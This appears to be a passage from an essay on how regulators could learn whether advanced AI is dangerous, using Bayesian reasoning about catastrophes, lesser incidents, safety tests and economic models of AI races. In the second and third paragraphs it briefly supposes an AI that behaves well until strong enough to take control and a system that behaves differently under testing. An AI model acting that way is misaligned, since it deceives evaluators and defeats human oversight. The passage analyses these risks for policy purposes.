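A period without catastrophe is often only weak evidence of safety. In Gan's full-speed scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months. Suppose a regulator starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that this danger is real and a 50 percent chance that there is none. After 15 months without a catastrophe, the probability that the danger is real has fallen only to 41 percent. If it is real, the chance of catastrophe in the last three months is 65 percent.

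Lesser incidents could reveal much more, because they happen more often and people survive them. Suppose AI has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and that dangerous AI causes one serious incident a year on average, while safe AI causes one every ten years. A single incident in the first year raises the probability of danger to about 50 percent. If none occurs in the first three years, the probability falls to under 2 percent. But this inference is reliable only if small failures and fatal ones have the same causes. A system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take control would cause no incidents before then.

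Safety tests could show how a system behaves in situations it has not yet encountered in use, and whether a safeguard that worked on one model still works on the next. The second result would be direct evidence on whether early lessons carry over, as Gan assumes. We learn little from tests if a system behaves differently during testing, or if the next model is very different from the one that passed.

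The economic models make simple assumptions about how society learns about the danger. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the disaster either happens or doesn't, and there are no lesser incidents. In Gans's model, a warning can fail to come, but it is never a false alarm. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow almost any kind of evidence, including late results that change the meaning of earlier ones, but they don't say where it comes from.

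Gan assumes that outside assessors can measure the hazard rate itself. His ceiling comes to about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Assessors would need about 15 years without a catastrophe to confirm that rate with 95 percent confidence from the record alone, but development in his scenario takes at most 30 months. They would have to rely on tests and lesser incidents.

Even good evidence may not change what companies do. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that smaller disasters will not slow a winner-take-all race. A catastrophe would harm each competitor equally no matter who caused it, so its size does not affect the decision to move first. This holds only if a competitor that waits faces the same danger anyway. If waiting made a catastrophe less likely, smaller disasters would give everyone a reason to slow down. Tan proposes changing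 incentives directly, by making developers liable for unsafe deployment and having the winner share its gains.
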